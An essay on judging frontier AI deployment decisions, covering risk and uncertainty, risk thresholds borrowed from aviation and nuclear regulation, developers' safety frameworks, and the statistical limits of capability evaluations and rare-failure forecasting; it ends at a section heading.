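# Telling Calculated Risks from Blind Gambles When Deploying Frontier AI

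## What separates a calculated risk from a gamble

Frontier AI systems are general-purpose AI systems at or near the limit of current technology. Someone at the company that built such a system has to decide whether to deploy it, which means putting it to real use, either by selling it to the public or by using it internally. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, that the most advanced systems are often first used inside the company, and that outsiders know far less about those internal decisions than about public releases.

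Whoever decides whether to release an AI model usually has a finished model in which testers have looked for dangerous behaviour and found nothing disqualifying. Users will soon put it to purposes that no tester tried, but holding it back would deprive people of whatever good it would have done.

A decision to deploy is a calculated risk if the decision-maker has identified the possible harms, has evidence that bounds their probability, and has allowed for what remains unknown. Without those grounds, the same decision is a gamble, whether or not it turns out well. This use of "gamble" differs slightly from the everyday one, which includes roulette, where the player knows the odds exactly. A gamble in this sense is more like betting on a wheel that nobody has inspected.

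### Why neither the size of the risk nor the outcome settles it

Suppose one company has good evidence that a deployment carries a 1% chance of a serious accident, compares that with a limit it set beforehand, and goes ahead. A second company releases its system without assessing the risk, and investigators later find that the chance of an accident was one in a million. The second release was much safer, but it was still a gamble, because the company knew nothing at the time that distinguished it from a release with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Acting the same way, the company would have released the more dangerous system too.

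Nor does "calculated" mean "acceptable". A thoroughly documented 30% chance of catastrophe is an excellent reason to say no.

Good outcomes are weak evidence of good decisions. A release with a 1% chance of serious harm goes well 99 times in 100, and one with a 20% chance goes well 80 times in 100, so seeing one release go well shifts the odds towards the lower risk by a factor of only 99/80, or about 1.24. Even a long clean record is weaker evidence than people tend to assume. A hundred harmless releases in a row favour a risk of 0.1% per release over a risk of 1% by only about two and a half to one, even on the generous assumption that all hundred carried the same risk.

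That assumption can fail without warning. In *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, Fauriat (2026) retells the old philosophers' story of a turkey that is fed every morning and grows surer each day that it will be fed the next. It is most certain just before it is slaughtered for the holiday. The turkey's statistics were fine, but all its data came from the period when the farmer had a reason to feed it. Fauriat also imagines a sailor who puts the chance of needing a satellite phone on a crossing at 20%. The crossing happens only once, so a sailor who leaves the phone ashore and arrives safely learns very little about whether leaving it was wise. A conclusion can also be correct and still rest on too little evidence, as the nonprofit evaluator METR found in one case in 2026.

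So the judgement has to fall on what the decision-maker knew, and on how well.

### Risk and uncertainty

The usual starting point is the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. With risk, people know how often each outcome occurs across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with house fires. An insurer cannot predict which house will burn but knows roughly how many will, and can therefore treat the losses as a regular expense. With uncertainty, the situation is so nearly unique that there is no such group. Knight's example is a manufacturer considering enlarging a factory. The manufacturer can estimate how the venture will go, but has too few comparable ventures to learn how often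 such estimates are wrong.

Releasing a new AI model is much more like the factory than the fires. Earlier releases exist, but each new model differs from its predecessors in what it can do, which is what matters. Knight conceded that the difference between the factory and the fires is one of degree, since anyone can group cases into a class by accepting a loose enough likeness. The argument that "none of our earlier AI models caused a catastrophe" relies on such a loose class.

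Knight also raised an objection to his own distinction. He wrote that when a person faces a single decision, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable, because people turn their opinion into odds and act on those odds. By this reasoning, if a company's best guess is 1%, it shouldn't matter whether the figure came from records or from somebody's judgement.

Part of the reply comes from Knight, who insisted that people make two judgements, one about the outcome and one about how far to trust the first, and that action depends as much on the second. For a deployment, the second judgement is confidence, meaning the probability that the safety argument is sound, as distinct from the level of risk stated in the argument. The other part of the reply is that a company can usually wait and find out more instead of saying yes or no now. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends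 a good deal on where the 1% came from.

### Chance and ignorance

Knight also illustrates this with an urn that holds three red balls for every black one. One man knows the proportion, so for him the chance of drawing red is 75%. Another knows only that the urn contains both colours, and if he has to bet, he must treat the chances as equal. Both men are uncertain about the draw, but most of the second man's uncertainty is about the proportion, which he could learn by counting the balls.

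Engineers call uncertainty that comes from chance aleatory and uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge epistemic. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) classify uncertainty as epistemic if the person building the analysis sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better analysis, and as aleatory if not. The classification therefore depends on judgement, and the two kinds often occur together, as Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) note in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*. For instance, gusts of wind against a building vary by chance, but engineers learn the pattern of the gusts from limited records, so Li and colleagues treat the description of that pattern as partly epistemic.

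When many firms use the same AI model, a single percentage can hide the difference between a calculated risk and a gamble. Suppose 10,000 firms adopt a model and each has a 1% probability of a serious failure. If the failures are independent, about 100 firms will have one. But suppose instead that the 1% reflects uncertainty about whether every copy of the model shares a flaw that would cause a serious failure at every firm. Then there is a 99% probability that no firm has a failure and a 1% probability that all 10,000 do. The expected number of failures is 100 in both cases. A company can budget for the first situation, much as an insurer does. In the second, adding more firms doesn't make the total number of failures more predictable, but a few more weeks of investigation might reveal whether the flaw exists.

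### Harms that nobody has listed

With both kinds of uncertainty, people know what they are uncertain about. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study by Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), describes a worse predicament called deep uncertainty. Here analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, how the system works, what probabilities to attach to its uncertain parts, or how to value the results. The study adds that forces hard to imagine from present experience may dominate the long-term future.

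The possible outcomes are especially hard to list for frontier AI. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) draws a comparison with medicine. Regulators who worry that a new drug will damage the liver already know what liver damage looks like and how serious it is, so they mainly need to learn how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, many potential harms "have neither occurred nor been meaningfully imagined". A deployment involves deep uncertainty when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the list of outcomes, or the risk model, which is the account of how harm could arise that they use to calculate a risk estimate. Disputes over how much each outcome matters are part of setting the risk limit.

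An incomplete list does particular damage because it leaves no trace in the result. Analysts who estimate the total probability of harm usually add up contributions from separate scenarios:

P(harm) = Σ P(harm | scenario) × P(scenario)

Suppose twelve scenarios together contribute 0.5% to the risk, and a thirteenth that nobody thought of would add 2 percentage points. The analysts will report 0.5%, perhaps with a range of 0.3% to 0.8%. That range reflects their doubts about the twelve scenarios but does not include the thirteenth, which in Fauriat's words "does not appear at all".

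Fauriat holds that no formal method can certify a list of harms as complete, because the method would need a list of its own. He instead recommends habits such as hostile review and imagining in advance that the project has failed. Carpenter and colleagues are more hopeful. They sort events into the unimagined, the imagined but not yet observed, and the observed. They propose that standing teams write detailed disaster scenarios while insurance underwriters separately estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers for something similar. In one exercise, insurers estimate their losses from a car bomb laced with radioactive caesium, given a street corner in Atlanta and a wind direction. In the mathematical model that Carpenter and colleagues build, their process yields better risk estimates than relying on past events alone, but this result rests on assumptions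 about what the work costs, and they did not test the process on real AI risks. Their position is still close to Fauriat's, because they accept that the process can lengthen the list of harms but cannot show that it is complete.

### Six questions for any deployment

These distinctions suggest six things to ask before saying yes.

1. Have the decision-makers identified the harms and set a limit? The limit, or risk threshold, has to exist before the results come in. A company that chooses it afterwards can always choose one that it has met.

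2. Does evidence bound the probability of those harms? A bound is a ceiling that the evidence supports, which is more than a best guess. Ziosi and colleagues warn that test results alone cannot express risk, and that testers may give an AI model fewer attempts, less computing power or weaker tools than later users will.

3. Does an argument connect the evidence to real use? Fauriat's account of the Challenger space shuttle disaster shows what a missing connection can cost. The engineering analysis gave too little weight to how the O-rings, the seals that failed, would behave at launch-day temperatures outside the range for which the engineers had calibrated it.

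4. How likely is that argument to be wrong? A polished document is a poorer guide to this than it used to be. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, observe that a good written argument for safety once showed that its authors understood the system, and that time pressure and AI-drafted text now weaken the inference.

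5. Does the choice survive what is still unknown? One way to find out is to replace each doubtful assumption with the worst one that the evidence still permits, and see whether yes remains the right answer.

6. Would anyone notice a mistake in time? "In time" means while the company can still restrict or withdraw the AI model. Ziosi and colleagues describe current monitoring after release as largely voluntary and fragmented.

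A calculated risk may not need a good answer to all six questions. Thin evidence on the second might be acceptable for a release to a hundred users with a working off switch. A prompt alarm helps much less when nobody can reverse the harm. If Fauriat is right, no one can answer the first question completely, so requiring a complete answer would make every deployment a gamble, along with every new drug and bridge, and the standard would be useless for telling decisions apart. The harder problem is deciding how good each answer has to be, and whether a strong answer to one question can make up for a weak answer to another.

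### Four approaches

Researchers have developed four bodies of work that bear on these questions, each with a different one at its centre.

Capability evaluations test what an AI model can do, especially whether it could cause serious harm or help someone cause it. They provide much of the evidence for the second question, whether anything bounds the probability of harm.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in several other industries write them, and AI developers have begun using them to address the third question, how to get from test results to a claim about real use.

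Research on model uncertainty addresses the fourth question by working out how much a decision-maker should adjust a reassuring risk estimate to allow for possible errors in the model and reasoning behind it.

Deep-uncertainty decision theory addresses the fifth question by offering rules for choosing when the evidence supports no single probability. Lempert and colleagues, for example, look for strategies that do reasonably well across many plausible futures rather than the best strategy for one forecast.

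The four can conflict. Ziosi and colleagues caution that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety, so a deployment with a well-argued safety case could still look reckless to someone who starts from the fifth question. None of the four specifies how much harm a company may risk or provides the means to withdraw an AI model that turns out to be dangerous, so the first and last questions need answers from elsewhere.

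## Deciding how much risk is acceptable, and compared with what

Suppose a company's analysts conclude that a new AI model has a 0.5% chance of contributing to a disaster within a year. One executive finds that reassuring and another appalling. More analysis won't settle their disagreement, because neither has said how much risk would be too much. In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, then estimates the risk and compares the estimate with those criteria. A company with no limit has nothing to compare its 0.5% with, so the estimate plays no part in the decision, and the company might have gone ahead even at 5%.

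### How nuclear power and aviation write their limits

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, looked at how regulators in other dangerous industries set limits. Some of their examples:

| Field | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year |
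| Dutch nuclear power | An accident that kills 10 people | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| Dutch nuclear power | An accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in a billion a year |

A complete risk limit specifies the size of the harm, its probability, the period, and who is exposed. Changing any of these changes how strict the limit is. Even at one failure per billion flight-hours, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year would average one failure a century. US nuclear regulators set one limit for individuals within 1 mile of a plant and another for the population within 50 miles.

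The UK nuclear figures leave a wide band between "unacceptable" and "broadly acceptable" risk, where operators must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The Dutch rule is stricter about large accidents. An accident that kills a hundred times as many people must be ten thousand times rarer, so the regulator prefers many small accidents to one large one with the same expected number of deaths.

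The number of ways of causing harm that a limit covers also matters. US regulators once set three separate limits for rocket launches, each 30 in a million, for debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. An AI company that set separate but equal limits for twenty scenarios, and never added them up, could accept twenty times the risk that any one limit allows.

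For an AI model, a limit might require the probability that this deployment leads to an attack killing at least 1,000 people, anywhere in the world, within three years to stay below 1 in 100,000. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period would fit the business cycle, but point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a one-year limit would miss an attack of that kind. The limit probably has to be worldwide because the companies have customers around the world.

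None of this shows where the 1 in 100,000 should come from. Some regulators have looked at the risks people accept in ordinary life, such as driving. The US nuclear regulator compared nuclear power with coal, the rival way of generating electricity. Most regulators seem to have copied each other. Their limits are quite similar for the risk to one individual, commonly one in a million a year, but not for large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits range from 1 in a million a year for moving dangerous substances in the UK to 1 in 100 billion a year for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. So an AI company can use the same form of limit, but it can't take the right number from existing ones.

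### Should frontier AI have risk thresholds?

Koessler and colleagues think companies should use risk thresholds, though in a limited role. They argue that a risk threshold addresses harm, which is what people care about, while a limit on computing power or on some capability addresses a proxy for harm. Thresholds in a common unit, such as expected deaths, also let a company spend its safety budget consistently across cyberattacks and biological weapons. And if a company sets a limit before seeing the results, it can't easily change the limit to suit them.

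Koessler and colleagues worry mainly that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. Past cases offer little guidance, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their AI models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. Testing can't settle the estimates for very small risks because it would take too many tests. A threshold also tempts companies to understate the risk rather than raise the limit. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues propose giving each step of a scenario to a different assessor, so that no assessor controls the final figure. For example, one person would estimate how much the AI model helps an attacker acquire a pathogen, and another would estimate how much it helps the attacker release it.

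Their compromise is to use risk thresholds indirectly, to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company decides its AI model must not raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by more than 0.1 percentage points. It assumes that ten groups try each year, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of success, so the yearly chance without the AI model is about 0.2%. Analysts judge that an AI model able to explain textbook biology would improve each group's chance to 1 in 4,000, adding about 0.05 points. One able to troubleshoot failed laboratory work would improve it to 1 in 500, adding about 1.8 points. The company therefore sets its capability threshold at laboratory troubleshooting, and its testers can look for that skill without estimating the probability of an attack each time they test a model.

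This makes the daily decision easier, but the uncertainty remains in the risk model. If a hundred groups try each year instead of ten, even the textbook help adds 0.5 points and exceeds the limit. A precise capability threshold can make people forget that the figure of ten groups was a guess.

Koessler and colleagues accept this, and say that for now risk thresholds should inform decisions, not determine them. They would even let a company keep a capability threshold that looks too loose by its own estimates, if it has good reason to distrust the estimates or if the capability brings large benefits. That is reasonable given how poor the estimates are, but it leaves the company much of the discretion that a threshold is supposed to remove. They also suggest that crossing the threshold could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, which could then have the power to veto the deployment.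 This seems better because nobody could quietly ignore the estimate, even though it wouldn't decide the matter.

### What developers have committed to

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is similarly indirect. Signatories must sort each serious risk into measurable tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and justify how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin in case tests missed some of the model's capabilities, those capabilities improve after the assessment, or users get around the safeguards. But signatories choose the acceptable level of risk themselves, and they can define their tiers without stating a probability.

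Few developers have stated how much risk they would accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored below 10%. None set a threshold that combined the severity of a harm with its probability. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. A release with a 1 in 10 chance of severe harm and one with a 1 in 10 million chance could therefore both be consistent with its definition.

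These scores cover only what companies put in writing. Some may have stricter figures in private, but outsiders can't hold them to those. Stelling and colleagues note that California law now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The fines also give developers a reason to write frameworks that are hard to violate.

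Collman, Rogero and Brewer judge five frameworks, four of them from early 2025, more harshly in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series. They found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or described a process for assigning probabilities to anything. They acknowledge that people would attack any number a company published, but consider that much of the reason to publish one, since critics can't correct an estimate they haven't seen. They also suspect that companies withhold numbers because honest ones would scare off investors and alarm politicians. The essay offers no direct evidence of that motive, and a company that didn't know the number would also leave it out.

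Politicians have started asking for limits too. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, beginning with the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee wants government, accountable to Parliament, to make the final decision about which risks society should accept. But responsibility within government is split between departments. In an answer on AI and weapons of mass destruction in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the UK's technology department explained that it does not set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in risk areas that belong to other departments.

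### What "very low" leaves out

Companies often rate risks with words instead of numbers, as Anthropic did in 2026. A rating of "very low" doesn't specify the probability, which harm it covers, over what period, to whom, or whether it assumes that the safeguards work. An aircraft engineer who works with limits of one in a billion may take "very low" to mean something that nobody will see in a lifetime, while an investor who is used to most start-ups failing may take it to mean 2%. Both could approve the same release and believe that they agreed. If the harm would kill 100,000 people, a risk of one in a million means an expected 0.1 deaths, and a risk of 2% means an expected 2,000.

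The problem gets worse when a sentence contains two such words. Stelling and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's framework ties its capability thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened" or "severe".

Risk ratings expressed in words also can't be added up. Ten releases that each carry a 0.1% risk have a combined risk of about 1% if the risks are independent, but nobody can calculate the combined risk of ten releases rated "very low". A company could also call a 0.1% risk "very low" one year and a 1% risk "very low" two years later, without changing the wording of its reports.

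Describing risk in words can still make sense when the evidence is thin, because a figure like "0.37%" looks far more precise than it is and readers may trust it too much. But a company can avoid false precision and still be clear if it defines its verbal scale beforehand. It could state, for example, that "very low" means a probability below 0.1% that the AI model plays a necessary part in an attack killing at least 1,000 people over the coming year. If the analysts can't say whether the risk is below 0.1%, they can't honestly use the label, and everyone benefits from knowing that. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators appear to use purely verbal thresholds very rarely.

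### Absolute, marginal and net risk

Even a precise risk estimate can mislead if it isn't clear what the analysts subtracted to get it. Suppose a release has an absolute risk of 0.5%, meaning a 0.5% chance that somebody will use the new AI model in a catastrophic attack in the next year. If most of those attackers would otherwise have succeeded with a rival's model, the release might raise the chance of an attack by only 0.1 percentage points, which is its marginal risk. If the model also helps defenders prevent other, equally bad attacks, lowering the chance by 0.2 points, the release's net risk is minus 0.1 points. With a limit of 0.2%, this release fails on absolute risk, passes on marginal risk, and counts as a safety improvement on net risk.

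The case for using marginal risk is strong when the danger already existed. If a library book explains how to do something harmful, an AI model that explains it equally well adds little risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than dangers that AI creates, such as losing control of an AI system. They add that the increase should be measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Developers already make such comparisons. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI looks for risks that are "net new", and one of Anthropic's standards concerns help with causing catastrophe "relative to other available tools".

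Choosing the baseline is difficult. It could be the world without AI, the world with rivals' current AI models, or the world with both those models and the company's own earlier ones. If every release resets the baseline, twenty releases could raise the yearly risk by 2 points without any company breaking a limit of 0.1 points per release.

A different problem with net risk is that harms and benefits rarely come in the same unit. Maritime regulators have weighed deaths against company revenue, which they used as a measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would suit AI, because revenue may not capture the value of something like a fundamental scientific advance. Yet ignoring benefits altogether would be odd, because delaying an AI model could also harm people if it would have sped up the discovery of a treatment they needed this year. Ziosi and colleagues point out that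 general risk management standards count both good and bad effects on an organisation's objectives, while safety standards count only the probability and severity of harm to people.

One sensible approach is to weigh the benefits when setting the risk limit but not when applying it, which is how Koessler and colleagues interpret practice elsewhere. A technology with greater expected benefits can have a looser limit, but the company can't reopen the trade-off at each release, when its own revenue is among the benefits. A company that prefers to argue from net risk should at least publish the calculation. Collman and colleagues complain that Anthropic, which was founded partly on the argument that its research would help the world understand AI and its risks, had not done this. When they wrote, they knew of no published analysis in which the company compared the risk it was creating with the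 risk it was removing.

### "If we hold back, someone else will release it"

Developers use the comparison with rivals to argue against holding back alone. If one company withholds a dangerous AI model, they say, its customers go to a competitor whose model is just as dangerous, and the attacks happen anyway. The cautious company also loses income and influence that it could have used to make AI safer, so total risk stays the same or even rises.

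A company may argue that releasing its AI model adds little risk because a rival will soon release a similar one. Parts of this argument can be checked. The rival has to be close behind, and its model has to be about as dangerous. If the rival is six months away, holding back gives people six months to fix vulnerable software. The first company to reach a new capability has a weak case, since no equivalent model exists yet. It also has to show that its own release won't make rivals hurry.

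The usual reply is that every developer can make the same argument. Suppose five companies each have an AI model that would be enough for an attacker. Under the legal "but for" test, which asks whether a harm would have happened without somebody's action, each company can truthfully answer that it would have, because of the other four. Each therefore reports a marginal risk of nearly zero, even though the five together create all of the risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that counting rivals' expected AI systems in the baseline could lead each company to behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers do measure risk relative to competitors, and worry that this could weaken standards across the industry.

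Any one company may well be right that stopping alone would achieve little. But that doesn't make the risk small or justify reporting the marginal figure without the absolute one. A company that makes this argument sincerely should also welcome a limit on absolute risk that binds all its competitors, because its objection was to holding back alone. One country can't easily impose such a limit. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that firms based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's legal reach, develop most of the leading AI models. It wants an international convention on AI safety as well as domestic law.

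### The people who did not choose the risk

Comparisons with driving overlook who consents to the risk and who benefits from it. Drivers choose to take a risk and get a journey in return. Someone whose hospital loses its computers in an AI-assisted attack may never have used the AI model or heard of the company behind it. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of the people affected, alongside numerical limits, among the conditions that can make a risk acceptable. But frontier AI could harm anyone, so a company can't ask everyone affected, and if everyone had to consent, one refusal would block any release.

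Other industries have the same problem on a smaller scale and have found partial substitutes for consent. The US nuclear regulator consulted the public on its safety goals. US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. Most importantly, a public authority usually sets the limit, and people who dislike it can try to vote for a different one. AI developers mostly lack even the weaker substitutes. Stelling and colleagues gave nearly all of them zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept. This lack of consent is a reason to set stricter limits on harm to bystanders than on harm to paying users, who at least chose the product. It also counts against letting a company offset harm to bystanders with benefits that go mainly to its customers.

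## What capability evaluations can and cannot rule out

A company that has set its capability threshold at laboratory troubleshooting still needs capability evaluations to find out whether its AI model can troubleshoot laboratory work. These tests can show quite convincingly that a model has a dangerous ability. It is much harder to show that the model lacks the ability, which is usually what a company hopes to do before a release.

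### From a harm to a score

Testers start with a harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon. They can't safely test for that, so they choose a stand-in they can measure. They then try to bring out the AI model's best performance (elicitation) and compare the result with a limit, leaving a margin in case the test understated the danger.

Anthropic went through these steps in November 2026 with its AI model Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. People used the model on research tasks, including one on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not humans. Of the 16 participants on that task, 13 said they could not have finished it within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the company's earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored above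 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's second threshold for biological risk, and Mowshowitz agrees.

A stand-in can overstate or understate a model's dangerous abilities. An AI model might be a great help with bacteriophages and useless with a dangerous pathogen, or the reverse. Standard test problems can also be tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the longest tasks that AI models complete four times out of five. Estimates based on standard test problems were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figures for its own internal work and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam extrapolated the test-based estimates, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss.

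Elicitation was also a problem in the biology exercise. Teams reported significant operational trouble, which Anthropic thought might come from its products and tools rather than the AI model. The same model might therefore have scored higher with better software.

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic did not say what score would have crossed the capability threshold. The scores rise with each release, and each time the company decides they are still too low to cross it.

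A company can set the margin by subtraction. Suppose an AI model becomes dangerous when it can solve 60 of 100 test problems. If experience suggests that skilled users get 15 more solutions out of a model than testers do, and that new tools will add another 10 within a year, the company should act when its testers get 35. Collman and colleagues credit Anthropic with a related precaution, watching for precursor capabilities, the easier skills that should appear before the dangerous one. Both precautions work best when ability grows smoothly. Mowshowitz expects a sudden jump at some point and doubts that this kind of exercise will give warning of it.

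### Why failure proves less than success

If an AI model completes a task once, it can do the task, provided the testers have ruled out a lucky guess or an answer memorised from its training data. Failure doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, because a better prompt, better tools, some extra training or more attempts might have brought it out. Collman and colleagues therefore describe test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and they criticise several companies' safety frameworks for treating them as an upper bound.

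Testers can miss an ability simply because they make too few attempts. Suppose an AI model solves a problem on one try in 50. Testers who give it ten tries have an 82% chance of seeing only failures. A user who gives it 200 tries has a 98% chance of at least one success, which is enough if the user can recognise a right answer. Ziosi and colleagues add that the abilities of frontier systems depend on the prompt, the connected tools and the other software they interact with. Customers will try many combinations that the testers did not.

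A clean result is less reassuring the more often the test misses an ability that is there. Suppose experts put the chance that a new AI model has some dangerous skill at 20%, and the test would detect the skill 80% of the time if it were present. A clean result then lowers the chance to about 5%. If the test would detect the skill only half the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 11%. A confirmed success, by contrast, shows that the model has the skill, whatever the miss rate.

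Collman and colleagues found that the frameworks they reviewed did not properly account for tests failing to detect a skill that an AI model has, and some did not acknowledge that this can happen. A company can roughly estimate how often its test misses a skill by running it on a model known to have that skill. But the skill may not be as easy to detect in a newer model.

### How much a clean record supports

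Some evaluations measure how often an AI model does something harmful, such as giving dangerous instructions despite its safeguards. Here statistics can turn a clean record into a bound. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of a clean record in n trials drops to 5% when the underlying rate, p, is about 3/n. At any higher rate, the chance is smaller, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on p.

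| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 100 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the upper bound, or even zero. But a company that has seen no failures in 3,000 trials can't tell whether its system will never fail or will fail 100,000 times.

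Running many trials is practical when a computer can administer and grade the test, but not when the exercise needs people. If all 16 participants in a study like Anthropic's had failed outright, the upper bound on the success rate of similar people would still have been 17%.

The 3/n rule also relies on conditions that are easy to break. The trials have to be independent. If testers ask 30 questions 100 times each, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the question, they effectively have 30 trials, so the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. The marker has to notice every failure, and missing half of them doubles the bound. Most importantly, the trials have to resemble real use. People who want dangerous instructions choose their questions carefully and can keep asking. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least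 one harmful answer.

Engineers who certify software for aircraft and nuclear plants met these limits decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much a long failure-free run should raise expectations. For someone who began with no idea of the failure rate, they found, a clean run gives only about even odds of another clean run of the same length. In terms of trials, if every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally plausible at the start, the chance that the next m trials will be clean after n clean ones is

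(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

A system that has passed 3,000 trials without a failure has about a 50% chance of passing the next 3,000 without one, and about a 9% chance of passing the next 30,000. Justifying a higher estimate requires good reasons, independent of the test record, to think the system is reliable, such as an understanding of how it works.

Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, reached a blunter conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. By the 3/n rule, showing that software fails less than once in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 340 years. Butler and Finelli showed that one shortcut, extrapolating from the rate at which programmers find and fix faults, still takes far too much testing. Another shortcut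 is to run several separately written programs together and assume that the programs rarely fail at the same moment, but they objected that nobody could confirm this assumption by experiment at such low failure rates.

An AI company may not need to make harmful answers as rare as one in a billion uses, because a single harmful answer rarely leads to a disaster. The rate it can tolerate depends on what happens after a harmful answer, which a test of the model's answers doesn't measure.

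### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Recording each trial as a pass or a fail discards information about how close the AI model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that information to predict failures that have not yet happened. For each query, they measure an elicitation probability, which is how often the query would produce the harmful output if repeated many times. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 will probably look safe in a single trial, but its elicitation probability is 0.1%.

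They then examine how the worst query gets worse as the number of queries grows. In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries works once in 10⁴ tries, and the worst of 1,000 queries works once in 10³. The tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that every further tenfold increase shrinks it by the same proportion. Among 10,000 queries the exponent should then be 2.25, so the worst one works about once in 180 tries, and among 100,000 it should work about once in 49. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, the general rule is

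log(−log Q(n)) = c − d log n

The researchers find c and d by fitting a straight line to the ten most dangerous queries in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records and maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line.

In the main experiment, the queries were requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the extreme ones. A forecast that is too low makes a model seem safer than it is. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were badly wrong.

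Most of these experiments measured the chance of one exact harmful answer, which takes little computation but leaves out other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time when the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the total risk from many queries that each look harmless. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the harmful output, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. A company that examined only its worst query would miss this risk.

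The method assumes that test queries come from the same population as real ones. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing them from past usage or a small trial release, but concede that attackers may adapt to the AI model and users may find new purposes for it. Their experiments also covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect the trend to continue beyond that, but a service that answers a billion queries a day is a million times larger than a test of 1,000. The method replaces the missing trials with an assumption about the shape of the curve, much like the extrapolation that Butler and Finelli rejected. It is therefore better at warning of failures than at ruling them out. A company that gets an alarming forecast can fix the problem before release, and an error of a factor of 50 may not matter much for that purpose.

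### Tests that AI models have outgrown

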